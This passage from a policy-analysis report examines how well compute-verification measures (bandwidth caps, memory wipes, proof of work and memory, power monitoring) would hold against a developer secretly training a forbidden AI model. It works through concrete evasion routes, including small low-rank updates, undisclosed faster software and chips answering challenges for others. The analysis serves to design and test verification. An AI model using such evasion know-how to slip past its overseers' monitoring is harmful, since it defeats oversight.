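Even 1 gigabyte of unwiped memory largely removes the benefit of very frequent wipes. An update smaller than 1 gigabyte could stay there through every wipe, so the developer would need to send it only once. At 100 KB/s, another gigabyte takes 2.8 hours to arrive. Wiping every 2.8 hours would therefore limit the rack to about 2 gigabytes of forbidden data, and wiping every minute would reduce this only to about 1 gigabyte (own arithmetic). If each of the 18 trays in a GB200 rack kept 1 gibibyte, the rack would have room for six of Clymer's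 3-gigabyte parts, and wipes would not stop his developer.

Clymer's two standards therefore don't match. A check that tolerates a missing gigabyte can't stop 5-megabyte updates, however often the verifier runs it. To benefit from one-minute wipes, the verifier would have to account for all but a few megabytes in each rack. It could count known files, such as the operating system, as part of the required data and query them too. But ordinary software is compressible, so a developer could still free some space by compressing those files.

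Clymer rates memory wipes as "maybe impractical", because firmware and undocumented memory may make it impossible to erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. He later became more optimistic about the measures he had proposed, but he singled out only output recomputation and proof of memory as probably workable.

### Ways to make wipes faster

Moving the disks out of the racks would help most. It would reduce Amodo Design's estimate from about 24 hours to 43 minutes and remove the spare flash capacity. The disks would then be on the other side of the capped connection, so a forbidden model stored on them would take as long to reach the rack as one from anywhere else. Developers would have to redesign how their servers store data, and Amodo Design lists designing such a data centre as future work.

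If the disks stay, the machine could write to all of them at once. Wiping 15 terabytes spread over eight drives like the one tested would take about three hours (own arithmetic). That may be acceptable once a week, but it's much too slow for the intervals in the table.

A shorter time limit would speed up the calculation itself. The assumed limit of one millisecond is cautious, since data centre networks respond within microseconds. With a limit of 10 microseconds, the machine could calculate only about 409 hashes before it had to answer, so γ could fall to 512. By Amodo Design's scaling rule, this would cut the discarded work to about a third, and a 43-minute wipe might take around 15 minutes (own arithmetic). The verifier's timer would have to be close to the rack.

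Another option is to send the machine random data instead of having it generate the data. The company rejected this because filling 500 terabytes, its figure for a whole rack, would take two to three hours over an ordinary link of 400 gigabits per second. A rack without disks has far less to fill. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives 13.39 terabytes of memory for the 72 AI chips in a GB200 rack. The same link could fill that in about four and a half minutes, and the fast cables that an agreement would otherwise remove could fill it in 33 seconds (own arithmetic). Filling the main processors' memory too would add to both times.

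Filling memory with truly random data sent over a fast connection looks like the most promising way to wipe a rack in half a minute. A machine can't recalculate such data, so the verifier has to rule out only help from other machines. However, the verifier would have to control a very fast connection into every rack and ensure that the developer never used it for anything else. The racks need a similar connection anyway to reload the approved model, because loading 1 terabyte at 100 MB/s would take 2.8 hours. Racks could take turns, with one 400 GB/s connection wiping 1,000 racks in a little over nine hours. They might pass forbidden data to one another before their turns, but only at the capped speed.

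Other ideas are less convincing:

- **Partial wipes.** Amodo Design plans to investigate wiping only part of each system at a time. Within a rack, though, a developer can quickly move data from one part to another, so this would need some way to keep the rest of the memory full during normal work.
- **Cutting the power.** Ordinary working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A verifier could use this to save time, but would have to be sure that the rack had no hidden batteries or permanent storage, which replaces a test of the data with an inspection of the hardware.

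### Training with very small parts

To defeat wipes every few minutes under the tighter cap, a developer would need a way to do useful training with each rack receiving only a few megabytes. The developer could either split a new model into tiny parts or make tiny changes to the approved model.

The evidence that a model can be divided into tiny parts is weak. The 3-gigabyte parts in Clymer's example come from a paper on a model split into 32 independent specialist models, called experts. To fit into a one-minute interval, the parts of a 100-gigabyte model would have to be about 5 megabytes each. That would mean about 20,000 experts, or 625 times as many as in the paper. Clymer knew of no one who had done this with a near-frontier model and wasn't sure it was possible, although he saw no strong argument against it.

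It might not work. At one byte per weight, a 5-megabyte expert has 5 million weights, a seventh as many as the smallest model that Charles and colleagues used to test low-communication training. The racks can't exchange much data while they work, so each expert would have to attempt tasks almost alone. A model that small seems unlikely to produce rollouts that would improve a frontier model. Even if the experts arrived in time, transferring 5 megabytes would take up 50 seconds of every minute.

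### Training with very small updates

Changing the approved model is easier, because after every wipe the verifier reloads most of what the developer needs. The developer has to send only the difference between the approved model and the forbidden one.

Low-rank adaptation, a common way to adapt a finished model cheaply, makes this difference small. A language model stores most of its weights in large square or rectangular tables. Changing every number in a table with d rows and d columns takes d² numbers. Low-rank adaptation instead trains two narrow tables, one with r columns and the other with r rows, and multiplies them to get the change:

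change to the table = A × B, which takes 2 × d × r numbers

If d is 8,192 and r is 1, the change takes 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million. For a model with 500 such tables, or about 34 billion weights, the full update is about 8 megabytes at one byte per number. Sending it at 100 KB/s would take 82 seconds, or 16 seconds if only 100 of the tables were changed (own arithmetic). Updates of this kind are therefore already about small enough, but how much a model can learn from them is uncertain.

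Whether a small update can hold what a model learns probably depends on the type of training. In reinforcement learning, a score that says only whether an attempt succeeded contains at most one bit of information. A million such scores contain at most 125 kilobytes, which would easily fit into a small update. This upper limit doesn't show that low-rank adaptation can capture all of that information, or that a developer could find the right update with few hidden chips. But it means that the size of the update alone may not prevent useful reinforcement learning.

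Teaching a model a large amount of new material would probably require a much larger update. At two bits of information per token, a trillion tokens of text would contain about 250 gigabytes, or 50,000 times as much as a 5-megabyte update could store (own arithmetic). A model doesn't need to memorise everything it reads, but a few megabytes are very unlikely to be enough for the knowledge and skills that a new frontier model gains in pre-training.

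Small changes also accumulate, because after each wipe the developer has to resend the whole difference from the approved model, not just the latest change. A hundred successive low-rank changes can add up to one that takes a hundred times as much space as each. The compression used in low-communication training has the same drawback, because it relies on the receiver still having the earlier updates. Covenant-72B's individual updates were about 2 gigabytes, but over the whole run they would have changed nearly all of its 72 billion weights. Sending the changed weights at one byte each would take more than eight days at 100 KB/s (own arithmetic).

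Frequent wipes should therefore hold much longer against a developer that wants to train a new model than against one that wants to improve an approved model. The danger from such improvements depends partly on which models the agreement approves. If the whitelist includes a very capable model, a few megabytes of further training might matter a great deal, for example by making it better at AI research. The parties could reduce this risk by approving weaker models, but these would be less useful to customers.

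Analysts should watch closely for experiments that measure how much a strong model improves per megabyte of update, especially over long periods of reinforcement learning. A large gain across many difficult tasks would be more worrying than good results on a short school-level mathematics test. Under the looser cap, an 8-megabyte update arrives in less than a second, so no practical schedule of wipes could keep it out.

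## Accounting for all computation and memory

An update of a few megabytes may get past bandwidth caps and memory wipes, but the rack that receives it still needs chip time and memory to produce rollouts. Proof of work and proof of memory are meant to check that declared tasks use nearly all of both, so that little of either is left for rollouts.

Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for the verifier to account for more than 95% of the computation. That leaves little room for error, because only the developer knows exactly how fast its software runs. If the software is 5.3% faster than the verifier believes, the developer can do the declared work on 95% of its chips and use the other 5% for something else.

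### The three estimates

For proof of work, the verifier calculates

share accounted for = (number of declared tasks × chip time per task) / total chip time

Suppose a data centre with 1,000 chips reports 10 million requests in a day, and each request takes 8 seconds on one chip. The requests account for about 22,200 of the 24,000 available chip-hours, or 93%, and the developer has to explain the other 7%.

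The verifier counts tasks from the recorded traffic, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as raw evidence of compute use. Rerunning a sample of the tasks shows that the recorded answers are real and gives the chip time per task. To measure total chip time, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests putting electricity meters on the servers to count the hours when chips are active. Because a manufacturer could help its own government cheat, the verifier may also need to measure how fast the chips are, by comparing them with known chips or by taking some apart and scanning their layers.

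Some errors in these estimates shrink as the verifier collects more data. If the standard deviation of the chip time per request is twice the average, the verifier can estimate the average to within about 1.1% from 32,000 reruns, and to within 0.2% from a month of reruns at 32,000 a day (own arithmetic, for one standard error). Other errors stay the same however many requests the verifier reruns. For example, Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, so even the capacity of a known set of chips is slightly uncertain.

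Suppose the verifier overestimates the number of tasks by 1% and the time per task by 3%, and underestimates the total by 2%. Independent accidental errors of these sizes would typically combine to about 3.7%. But a cheating developer will look for errors that all favour it, and these add up to nearly 6% (own arithmetic).

The formula also oversimplifies by treating a chip as either busy or free. When a model generates text, memory speed is usually the limit, and many of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity in use at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. A rack could therefore serve customers all day and still be able to run other calculations at the same time. An agreement that requires the verifier to account for 95% of "computation" needs to specify whether this means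 chip time or arithmetic.

### Why the threshold is 95%

Clymer chose 95% because he assumes that the developer has hidden about 5% of its chips. Those chips can produce rollouts whatever happens at the declared sites, so he thinks the developer gains little from declared chips once less than 5% of their capacity is free.

If the developer hides a share h of its chips and the verifier accounts for a share a of the rest, the capacity available for secret work is

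secret capacity = h + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

If a developer hides 5% of its chips and the verifier accounts for 95% of the declared capacity, the developer's secret capacity is 9.75% of the total, nearly double what the hidden chips provide alone. If the developer hides only 0.1%, the same check leaves it with 5.1%, about 50 times the hidden capacity. To limit the developer to a doubling in that case, the verifier would have to account for 99.9% of the declared capacity (own arithmetic).

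Clymer thinks that either strict accounting or strict output checks would be enough, because free capacity is of limited use for rollouts if very few of them can leave the rack unnoticed. But strict output checks do little against small experiments within a single rack, and accounting for computation is the most direct way to restrict those.

### How faster software frees chips

Suppose that the declared tasks appear to take up all of the chips' time, but the developer's software is really k times faster than the verifier believes. The tasks then take only 1/k of the time, so

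free share = 1 − 1/k

An undisclosed 20% gain in software speed frees 17% of the chips, and a doubling frees half of them. The table shows the gain that would free the same percentage of declared capacity as the developer has hidden, and how long the developer would need to achieve it at two illustrative rates of secret improvement.

| Hidden share | Share the verifier must account for | Gain that uses up the allowance | Time needed at 10% a year | Time needed if speed doubles each year |
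|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84% | 19% | 22 months | 3 months |
| 5% | 95% | 5.3% | 6 months | 27 days |
| 1% | 99% | 1.0% | 5 to 6 weeks | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 4 days | 13 hours |

*Own arithmetic.*

These rates cover only improvements the verifier doesn't know about, so they should be lower than the overall rate of progress in inference software. Developers have little reason to publish how fast their systems run, so even the overall rate is hard to establish. The estimates of algorithmic progress used for hidden chips don't help much, because they measure the computation needed for training rather than inference.

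Still, 5% is small compared with the speed gains from individual techniques. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, can roughly double the speed when a server has few requests. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 8-bit calculations at twice the peak rate of 16-bit ones. Even the deterministic software that makes reruns easier reduces speed by 5% to 20%, depending on the source, so if a verifier timed its reruns with this software while the developer ran something faster, the difference could use up the whole allowance.

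Stored results can save even more computation. Suppose a conversation has ten turns and each adds 1,000 tokens. A server that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes 55,000 tokens, while one that keeps the conversation's state in memory processes only 10,000 (own arithmetic). A verifier that reruns each turn from the beginning would therefore greatly overestimate the second server's work. The same problem arises if a developer pads its records with repeated requests and returns saved answers.

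An evader can defeat a 95% check based on chip time with very little new research, using ordinary engineering that the verifier doesn't know about. It can do that work before the agreement starts. Unless the verifier has another way to limit the uncertainty, an analyst estimating holding time should assume that this version of the check could fail on the first day.

### Reducing the uncertainty about speed

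The simplest remedy is for the verifier to write the fastest software it can for the approved model and base its estimates on that. A developer would then gain only from techniques that the verifier's engineers had missed. But if an honest developer's software were slower, its declared tasks would no longer account for all its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests helping such developers reach the assumed speed, possibly with compensation, but acknowledges that this would transfer technology between rivals. Some developers also have good reasons to run their chips less efficiently, such as giving customers faster answers.

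Exact reruns would also help, because faster software often rounds differently, and its outputs would then not match those of the declared procedure. The developer could still save time by storing results or by improving parts of the software that don't affect the arithmetic.

#### Filling the spare time

Customer demand falls at night, so even an honest developer can't account for all its capacity with real requests. It could switch off idle chips, and the verifier could use a meter to confirm that they were drawing almost no power. Alternatively, the verifier could require idle chips to work on puzzles.

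Large matrix multiplications are a good choice for these puzzles because chipmakers have already optimised them heavily and a chip's peak speed limits any further gain. Checking the results also takes little computation. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, a standard random test with five rounds needs about 2,000 times less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication (own arithmetic), although it can accept a wrong answer with a probability of up to 1 in 32.

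Puzzles fill only the time that the verifier knows is free. If declared requests appear to take up a share d of the chips' time and puzzles fill the rest, faster software still frees

free share = d × (1 − 1/k)

If requests take up 60% of the time and the developer has an undisclosed gain of 20%, 10% of its capacity is free. Lowering that to 5% would mean limiting requests to at most 30% of the time and spending the other 70% on calculations nobody needs (own arithmetic).

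#### Measuring power

Faster software may finish a task sooner, but it often performs about the same number of operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore describes an alternative in which the verifier estimates the total number of operations from the chips' power use and compares it with the number the declared tasks need. This should work better for inference than for training, which often repeats operations to save memory.

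The weakness is that the energy per operation varies. It depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, where the chip stores them and its voltage, all of which the developer controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives the most hidden work that a power reading could fail to exclude. As a share of the machine's capacity, it is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = (u × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + uncertainty in overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation

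time limit = γ × (1 − u)

Here u is the share of capacity that declared work uses, and γ is how many times faster the chip can run the hidden work than the declared work. On an A100, hidden 8-bit work can run twice as fast as declared 16-bit work, so γ is 2. If declared work uses half the capacity, the time limit alone would allow hidden work equal to a full day of declared operations.

For the A100 chips in the study, the worst-case bound was 116% of capacity. An actual schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 41%. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work under observed conditions and the agreement imposed the tightest restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9%. That is still just outside what Clymer asks for, and the analysis assumes a perfect meter and a truthful record of the declared work.

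The verifier can look at the pattern of electricity use instead of estimating the amount of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and idling). It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

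The method depends on clean recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed the best-hidden run and gave no sign of a fault. He used a single chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and his disguises did not adapt to the detector. He also did not test small low-rank updates diluted with other work. These had reduced detection to 43% in one earlier study and to between 48% and 88% in another, although an additional test in the second study restored it to at least 98%.

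A bigger limitation for an inference-only agreement is that Kimpson tested his detector on hidden training but not on hidden rollouts. Rollouts from a forbidden model with the same design as the approved one might have much the same electrical pattern as ordinary answers. The detector may be good at stopping a developer from calculating gradients on declared chips, but there is no evidence yet that it would stop the developer from using those chips to produce rollouts for hidden chips.

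### Accounting for memory

Proof of memory avoids much of the uncertainty about speed, because faster code doesn't change how many weights the approved model has. The verifier adds up the space needed for the model and the stored state of customers' conversations, compares the total with the memory in the rack, and requests random pieces of the data to check that the data is there.

In memory exhaustion, the verifier fills the remaining memory with random data, which the developer has to keep in place while the server works. This constrains the developer for longer than a memory wipe, which clears the rack at one moment but lets the developer fill it again afterwards.

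This restricts training more than proof of work does. A developer with free chip time but no free memory has nowhere to put gradients and other data needed for training, which for a model the size of Kimi K3 could exceed the 13.39 terabytes of memory on the chips in a GB200 rack. One reader of Clymer's post suggested that just checking that each chip's memory holds the approved weights might leave too little room for the intermediate results of training. Clymer agreed that this was a valid measure, but the reader's version needed monitoring software on the servers, and Clymer wanted checks that didn't require trusting existing hardware.

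But accounting for 95% of memory isn't enough to stop rollouts. Five percent of a GB200 rack's memory is about 670 gigabytes, which could hold a forbidden 100-gigabyte model and the state of many conversations. The verifier would have to account for more than 99.25% of memory to leave less than 100 gigabytes unexplained. To detect an 8-megabyte change to the approved model, it would have to account for all but about 0.00006% (own arithmetic). Such a change can also reuse the approved weights already in memory, so proof of memory does little to stop it.

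#### Storing data or recomputing it

A developer can often save memory by doing more computation, or the reverse. If a model stores 100 kilobytes of state per token, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 1 gigabyte, but the text takes only about 20 kilobytes (own arithmetic). A developer could delete the state and recalculate it from the text when the verifier asks for it. As with memory wipes, the verifier needs a short time limit to prevent this.

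If the verifier checks only chip time, a developer can store saved results in memory and use the chip time this frees for other work. If it checks only memory, a developer with spare chip time can free memory by deleting data and recreating it as needed. Checking both is much stricter than checking only one, especially if the memory is already full, leaving no room for saved results.

Keeping memory full hinders honest developers too. The space that conversations need changes constantly, so the server would have to delete random data when customers arrive and receive new data when they leave. If the verifier instead reserved a fixed amount of space, the server could handle fewer conversations at once.

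A cheating developer may still be able to make some use of memory that is already full. Theoretical work on "catalytic" computation shows that a program can sometimes borrow full memory, alter its contents and restore them afterwards. It is unclear whether this could help with anything as demanding as AI training, and a check made before the contents were restored would expose it.

### Experiments with puzzles and memory challenges

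*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* reports tests of four probes on Nvidia chips. The verifier sends a challenge and infers from the response time whether the chip is busy or its memory is full. None of the probes adds up customers' requests.

- **Hash puzzles.** The chip searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. On a T4, an older and smaller chip, solutions took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and a 9-gigabyte model caused more delay than a 2-gigabyte one.
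- **Sequential puzzles.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. Response times on the T4 were much more consistent than for hash puzzles.
- **Matrix puzzles.** These use the same parts of the chip as AI models do. On an H100, larger models delayed the solutions more.
- **Memory challenges.** The chip stores a 60-gigabyte block of random data and has to use it to calculate an answer. On an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host computer's memory instead of the chip's own. A model with 72 billion weights pushed part of the block out of the chip's memory, and this also caused a visible delay.

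The three kinds of puzzle used noticeable amounts of power and slowed the language models. The memory challenges, which came at random intervals of up to two minutes, had almost no effect on power use or the models' speed, but they took up most of the chip's memory.

These results show that the probes respond to what a chip is doing, but Clymer's threshold requires a much stronger finding. The study sets no formal pass mark and gives no rates of false alarms or missed violations. It describes the measurements as indicators rather than proof.

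The randomness of hash puzzles also limits their precision. The time to find a solution has a standard deviation about equal to its average, so 300 solutions, the number used to compare the models on the T4, measure a chip's speed only to within about 11%. Getting within 5% with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 solutions (own arithmetic). The clearest result for the memory challenge compares a block entirely in place with one entirely elsewhere. If the delay is proportional to the missing data, moving 5% of the block would add only about 18 milliseconds (own arithmetic), which might be hard to distinguish from ordinary network delays.

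Another chip could also answer a challenge meant for the declared chip. The study proposes identifying the type of chip by its rounding errors, but accepts that an identical chip elsewhere would pass. This limitation may be reasonable when checking a cloud service, but a state with hidden H100s could use them to answer for its declared ones.

### How close the methods are to use

Published judgements of readiness differ partly because they concern different methods. Clymer rates proof of work and proof of memory together as "probably practical" with a year's notice, but warns that there are many snags and no robust demonstration. In a later, more optimistic note, he expected some of his measures to reach the prototype stage within months, but he singled out proof of memory and didn't mention proof of work. This difference makes sense because a verifier can count stored data without knowing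 how fast the developer's software is.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about compute accounting with external sensors. It describes the method as promising because existing data centres could install it, but lists estimating how fast a given task can run at best as an unsolved problem. It predicts that evaders will be able to get round such technical checks until there is substantial progress. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes resource accounting only as one of several additional defences against evasion.

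*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proof of learning, a relative of Shavit's scheme for checking training runs, as "requires R&D". Proof of learning checks whether a declared training run happened, so the rating is little evidence of whether a verifier could detect spare capacity in a data centre.

As of November 2026, no one appears to have published a demonstration that accounts for 95% of a working data centre's computation. The A100 study's 5.9% bound comes closest numerically, but it depends on restrictions that an agreement would have to impose. Kimpson's detector and the memory challenges have run only on individual chips. A convincing prototype would have to cover a full rack serving realistic requests while an independent team tries to free 5% of its capacity unnoticed.

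## How long comparable technical limits lasted

No country has operated a compute-verification agreement, so there is no record of one failing. Engineers, companies and governments have worked around other technical restrictions, however, and the dates give a rough idea of how long that takes once capable people have a reason to try. In the cases below with clear dates, the first workaround appeared between one month and about a year after the restriction was announced.

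The table includes only cases whose main dates come from an official document, a research paper or an established publication. It gives separate dates for when a workaround was first demonstrated and when people could use it at scale, because the gap between the two can be long.

| Restriction | Announced | In effect | Workaround first shown | Usable at scale | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
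| US limit on chip-to-chip speed | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 | About November 2022 (1 month) | By October 2023 (12 months at most) | Yes, with new criteria from 17 November 2023 |
| Nvidia's mining limiter, first version | February 2021 | February 2021 | By about May 2021 (3 months at most) | At once | Yes, by about May 2021 |
| Mining limiter, second version | May 2021 | May 2021 | August 2021 (3 months), 70% of full speed | May 2022 (12 months), full speed | Only on two newer models |
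| Mining limiter, third version | Not announced separately | 2022 | May 2022 (under 5 months), 90% of full speed | At once | No confirmed repair |
| Proof-of-learning | March 2021 | Never adopted | August 2021 (5 months) | Not applicable | Partly, in 2023 |
| Secure processors, after fixes to a 2024 attack | 2024 or 2025 | 2024 or 2025 | September 2025 (21 months at most) | Unknown | Not easily |
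| Monitoring plan for nuclear tests | August 1958 | Never built | March 1959 in theory (7 months), summer 1959 in small trials (about a year) | Not by 1965 | Monitoring was good enough by the late 1960s |

*Intervals in brackets run from the announcement, or from the date in effect where there was no separate announcement (own arithmetic).*

### A speed limit on chips for China

In October 2022, the US government began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it passed two thresholds. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions, and to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed:

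score = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800. But this control did not cover chips with slower connections, however fast they calculated.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that these chips had reduced communication speeds so that Nvidia could keep selling to Chinese customers. Their exact launch date is uncertain. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, refers to an earlier report on the chips whose index number suggests a date of 8 November 2022, about a month after the announcement.

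CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Nvidia's chips as legal, but adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security came to see them as "nearly comparable" for training AI models. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau dropped the communication threshold, kept the one for computing speed, and added one for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. The revised rule took effect on 17 November 2023, so the communication threshold was in force for just under 13 months, though it had probably stopped having much effect long before that.

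DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on H800 chips, which would be a clear example of a developer using the workaround at scale. The table doesn't rely on this example, because the Bureau's judgement dates the failure to October 2023 at the latest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security left only two weeks between announcing the chip controls and enforcing them. Some companies asked for more time, but the agency replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. An agreement that takes a year to put in place would give a developer twice as long to prepare as that six-month delay.

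### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Miners of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, earned coins by running calculations on graphics cards, and in 2021 they were buying cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Nvidia therefore introduced a limiter that slowed the cards during mining. *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022) dates the first version to February 2021. Nvidia also had a commercial motive, since it sold separate cards for mining.

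Nvidia accidentally disabled the first version of the limiter by releasing a driver that lacked it. It then introduced an updated version, and in May 2021 it extended the limit to more of its cards. According to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, the mining software company NiceHash announced in August 2021 that it could reach 70% of full mining speed. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reports that in May 2022 the company announced a full workaround for some cards.

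Nvidia's RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB, released in 2022, had a third version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash recovered 90% of their mining speed soon after the full workaround for the other cards. The new version lasted less than five months, even though Nvidia's engineers had already seen the earlier workarounds.

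Independent tests are important for dating a workaround. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reports that several outlets confirmed NiceHash's full workaround, but that a tool released a couple of months earlier, which supposedly did the same thing, was malware. An analyst who had believed the claims about the earlier tool would have dated the limiter's failure too early.

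PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* describes the full workaround as the result of a year of back and forth between Nvidia and its opponents. For a verification agreement, the date of a partial workaround often matters more. Declared chips running at a twentieth of normal speed can add about as much computing power as hidden chips equal to 5% of the declared stock, so a developer doesn't need anything close to a full workaround.

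### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning, like Shavit's scheme, checks a declared training run by repeating parts of it between saved checkpoints. The original proposal, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), is secure only if faking the record of a run takes at least as much computation as honest training.

The proof-of-learning proposal appeared in March 2021. By August, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) had reported fake proofs that took significantly less work to produce than real ones. A second paper criticizing the scheme, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), followed a year later.

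In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a repair to proof-of-learning in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They added checks that the verifier can apply to every checkpoint instead of a small sample, using as little as 1.3% of the training computation. They report that their defences defeat every published attack on proof-of-learning, but they don't claim to have proved the method secure, and they invite other researchers to find new attacks.

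No agreement ever relied on proof-of-learning, so the five months before an attack was published measure how long the idea survived expert scrutiny. This makes it a useful precedent for output recomputation, although exact reruns may last longer because, unlike proof-of-learning, they don't have to tolerate small differences. Still, a new method with no published attack after five months has only lasted as long as proof-of-learning did.

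The original scheme also had to withstand only cheats who wanted to use less computation than an honest trainer. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model might be willing to use much more to deceive a verifier.

### Attacks on secure processors

Intel and AMD sell processors that encrypt data in memory so that even a data centre's owner should be unable to see what a customer is doing. In 2024, researchers published an attack on this kind of protection, and the two companies responded with software fixes. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, reports that the same team then bypassed the protection again with a device that costs less than 50 euros. The companies planned to publish their security advisories on 30 September 2025.

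Both companies have introduced these protections in several versions, so there is no single date from which to measure how long they lasted. The interval in the table runs only from the 2024 fixes to the second attack. The researchers don't expect an easy repair this time, because the weakness is in the hardware.

The second attack requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard. This may be hard for an outsider to get, but a developer under an agreement owns the building and employs the people who maintain the servers. A verifier that relied on these processors' built-in security would be at risk from the first day. This supports Clymer's decision, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, to consider only measures that don't require trust in chips already installed. The attack is much weaker evidence about how long a bandwidth cap would last, because a cap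 doesn't depend on keeping secrets inside a chip.

### Muffled nuclear tests

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, along with ships. Underground tests were the hardest to monitor, since seismic waves would be the only evidence of a deep explosion and the experts had data from only one such test. Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller complained that the conference had not discussed deliberate evasion (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

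Seven months later, the physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a theory that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel estimated a factor of about ten. Small British trials with conventional explosives in 1959 seemed to support the theory. So did American ones in March 1960, although they indicated a factor below 300.

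The idea made already difficult negotiations harder. Shortly before, the Americans had presented new data suggesting that many more earthquakes than expected would look like explosions. In April 1959, President Eisenhower proposed banning only tests that the parties could police, which would have left out underground tests. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, instead recommended telling the Soviets everything about the theory and proposing joint experiments. He doubted that experiments without nuclear explosions would convince anyone.

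The parties never agreed on a way to monitor underground nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. This was partly because of fear of muffled tests, but the parties also disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and many American politicians opposed a complete ban.

This fear turned out to be exaggerated. Richards and Zavales conclude that muffling is much less effective and practical than people thought in 1963. One American project planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a small test. By 1965, it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, even though the work didn't have to be secret. Earthquakes were also less of a problem than expected. In 1959, an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable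 from five-kiloton explosions, but the actual number was later found to be about zero.

Monitoring also improved, partly because the dispute brought seismologists much more money. American support for basic seismology was about $0.7 million a year before 1960. The government panel recommended about $18 million a year, roughly 25 times as much, and the government provided funding at that level. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network the experts had recommended.

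The nuclear case therefore shows that a theoretical workaround can appear within months and still be impractical years later. An analyst who treats every such workaround as an immediate failure may lead the parties to abandon an agreement they could have monitored.

### Why the intervals may be misleading

People are more likely to remember and write about restrictions that failed than ones that lasted. If five of ten restrictions fail within a year and the other five still work after five years, someone who hears only about the failures will conclude that restrictions last less than a year. Most of the cases in the table are well known because somebody defeated them, so they can't show how often restrictions fail.

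NiceHash wanted customers and the researchers wanted to publish, so both announced their successes. A state that found a way around a verification measure would hide it, so the measure might seem to hold long after the state could evade it.

A cheating developer would also need time to learn to use a method undetected. The formula for holding time includes this step, but most of the cases didn't involve it. Nvidia could sell its chips for China openly, and miners lost little if a new version of their software didn't work. A developer that has signed an agreement risks exposure each time it tries a method on declared chips, even if it has practised in private first. Only the nuclear case involved a similar need for secrecy, and its workaround took the longest to become practical.

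The incentives also differ. Mining was profitable enough for a software company to work on the limiter for a year. A state that believed its security depended on more powerful AI could assign far more people to the problem. Its researchers might be no faster at the hardest parts, but they could try many approaches at once.

The reasons for failure matter even more:

- **Mistakes.** Nvidia released the wrong driver, which tells us almost nothing about how long a well-implemented limit would last.
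- **Lenient rules.** The US government chose a threshold that chips could meet without losing much of their value for training.
- **Weak designs.** Researchers found flaws in proof-of-learning and in the secure processors. Similar flaws could exist in the verifier's equipment.

To defeat a strict bandwidth cap, a developer would need to invent a new way to train AI models. None of the cases shows how long it takes to do that in response to a restriction. The sample is also very small, and three of its seven rows concern successive versions of the same product.

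### The closest precedent for a bandwidth cap

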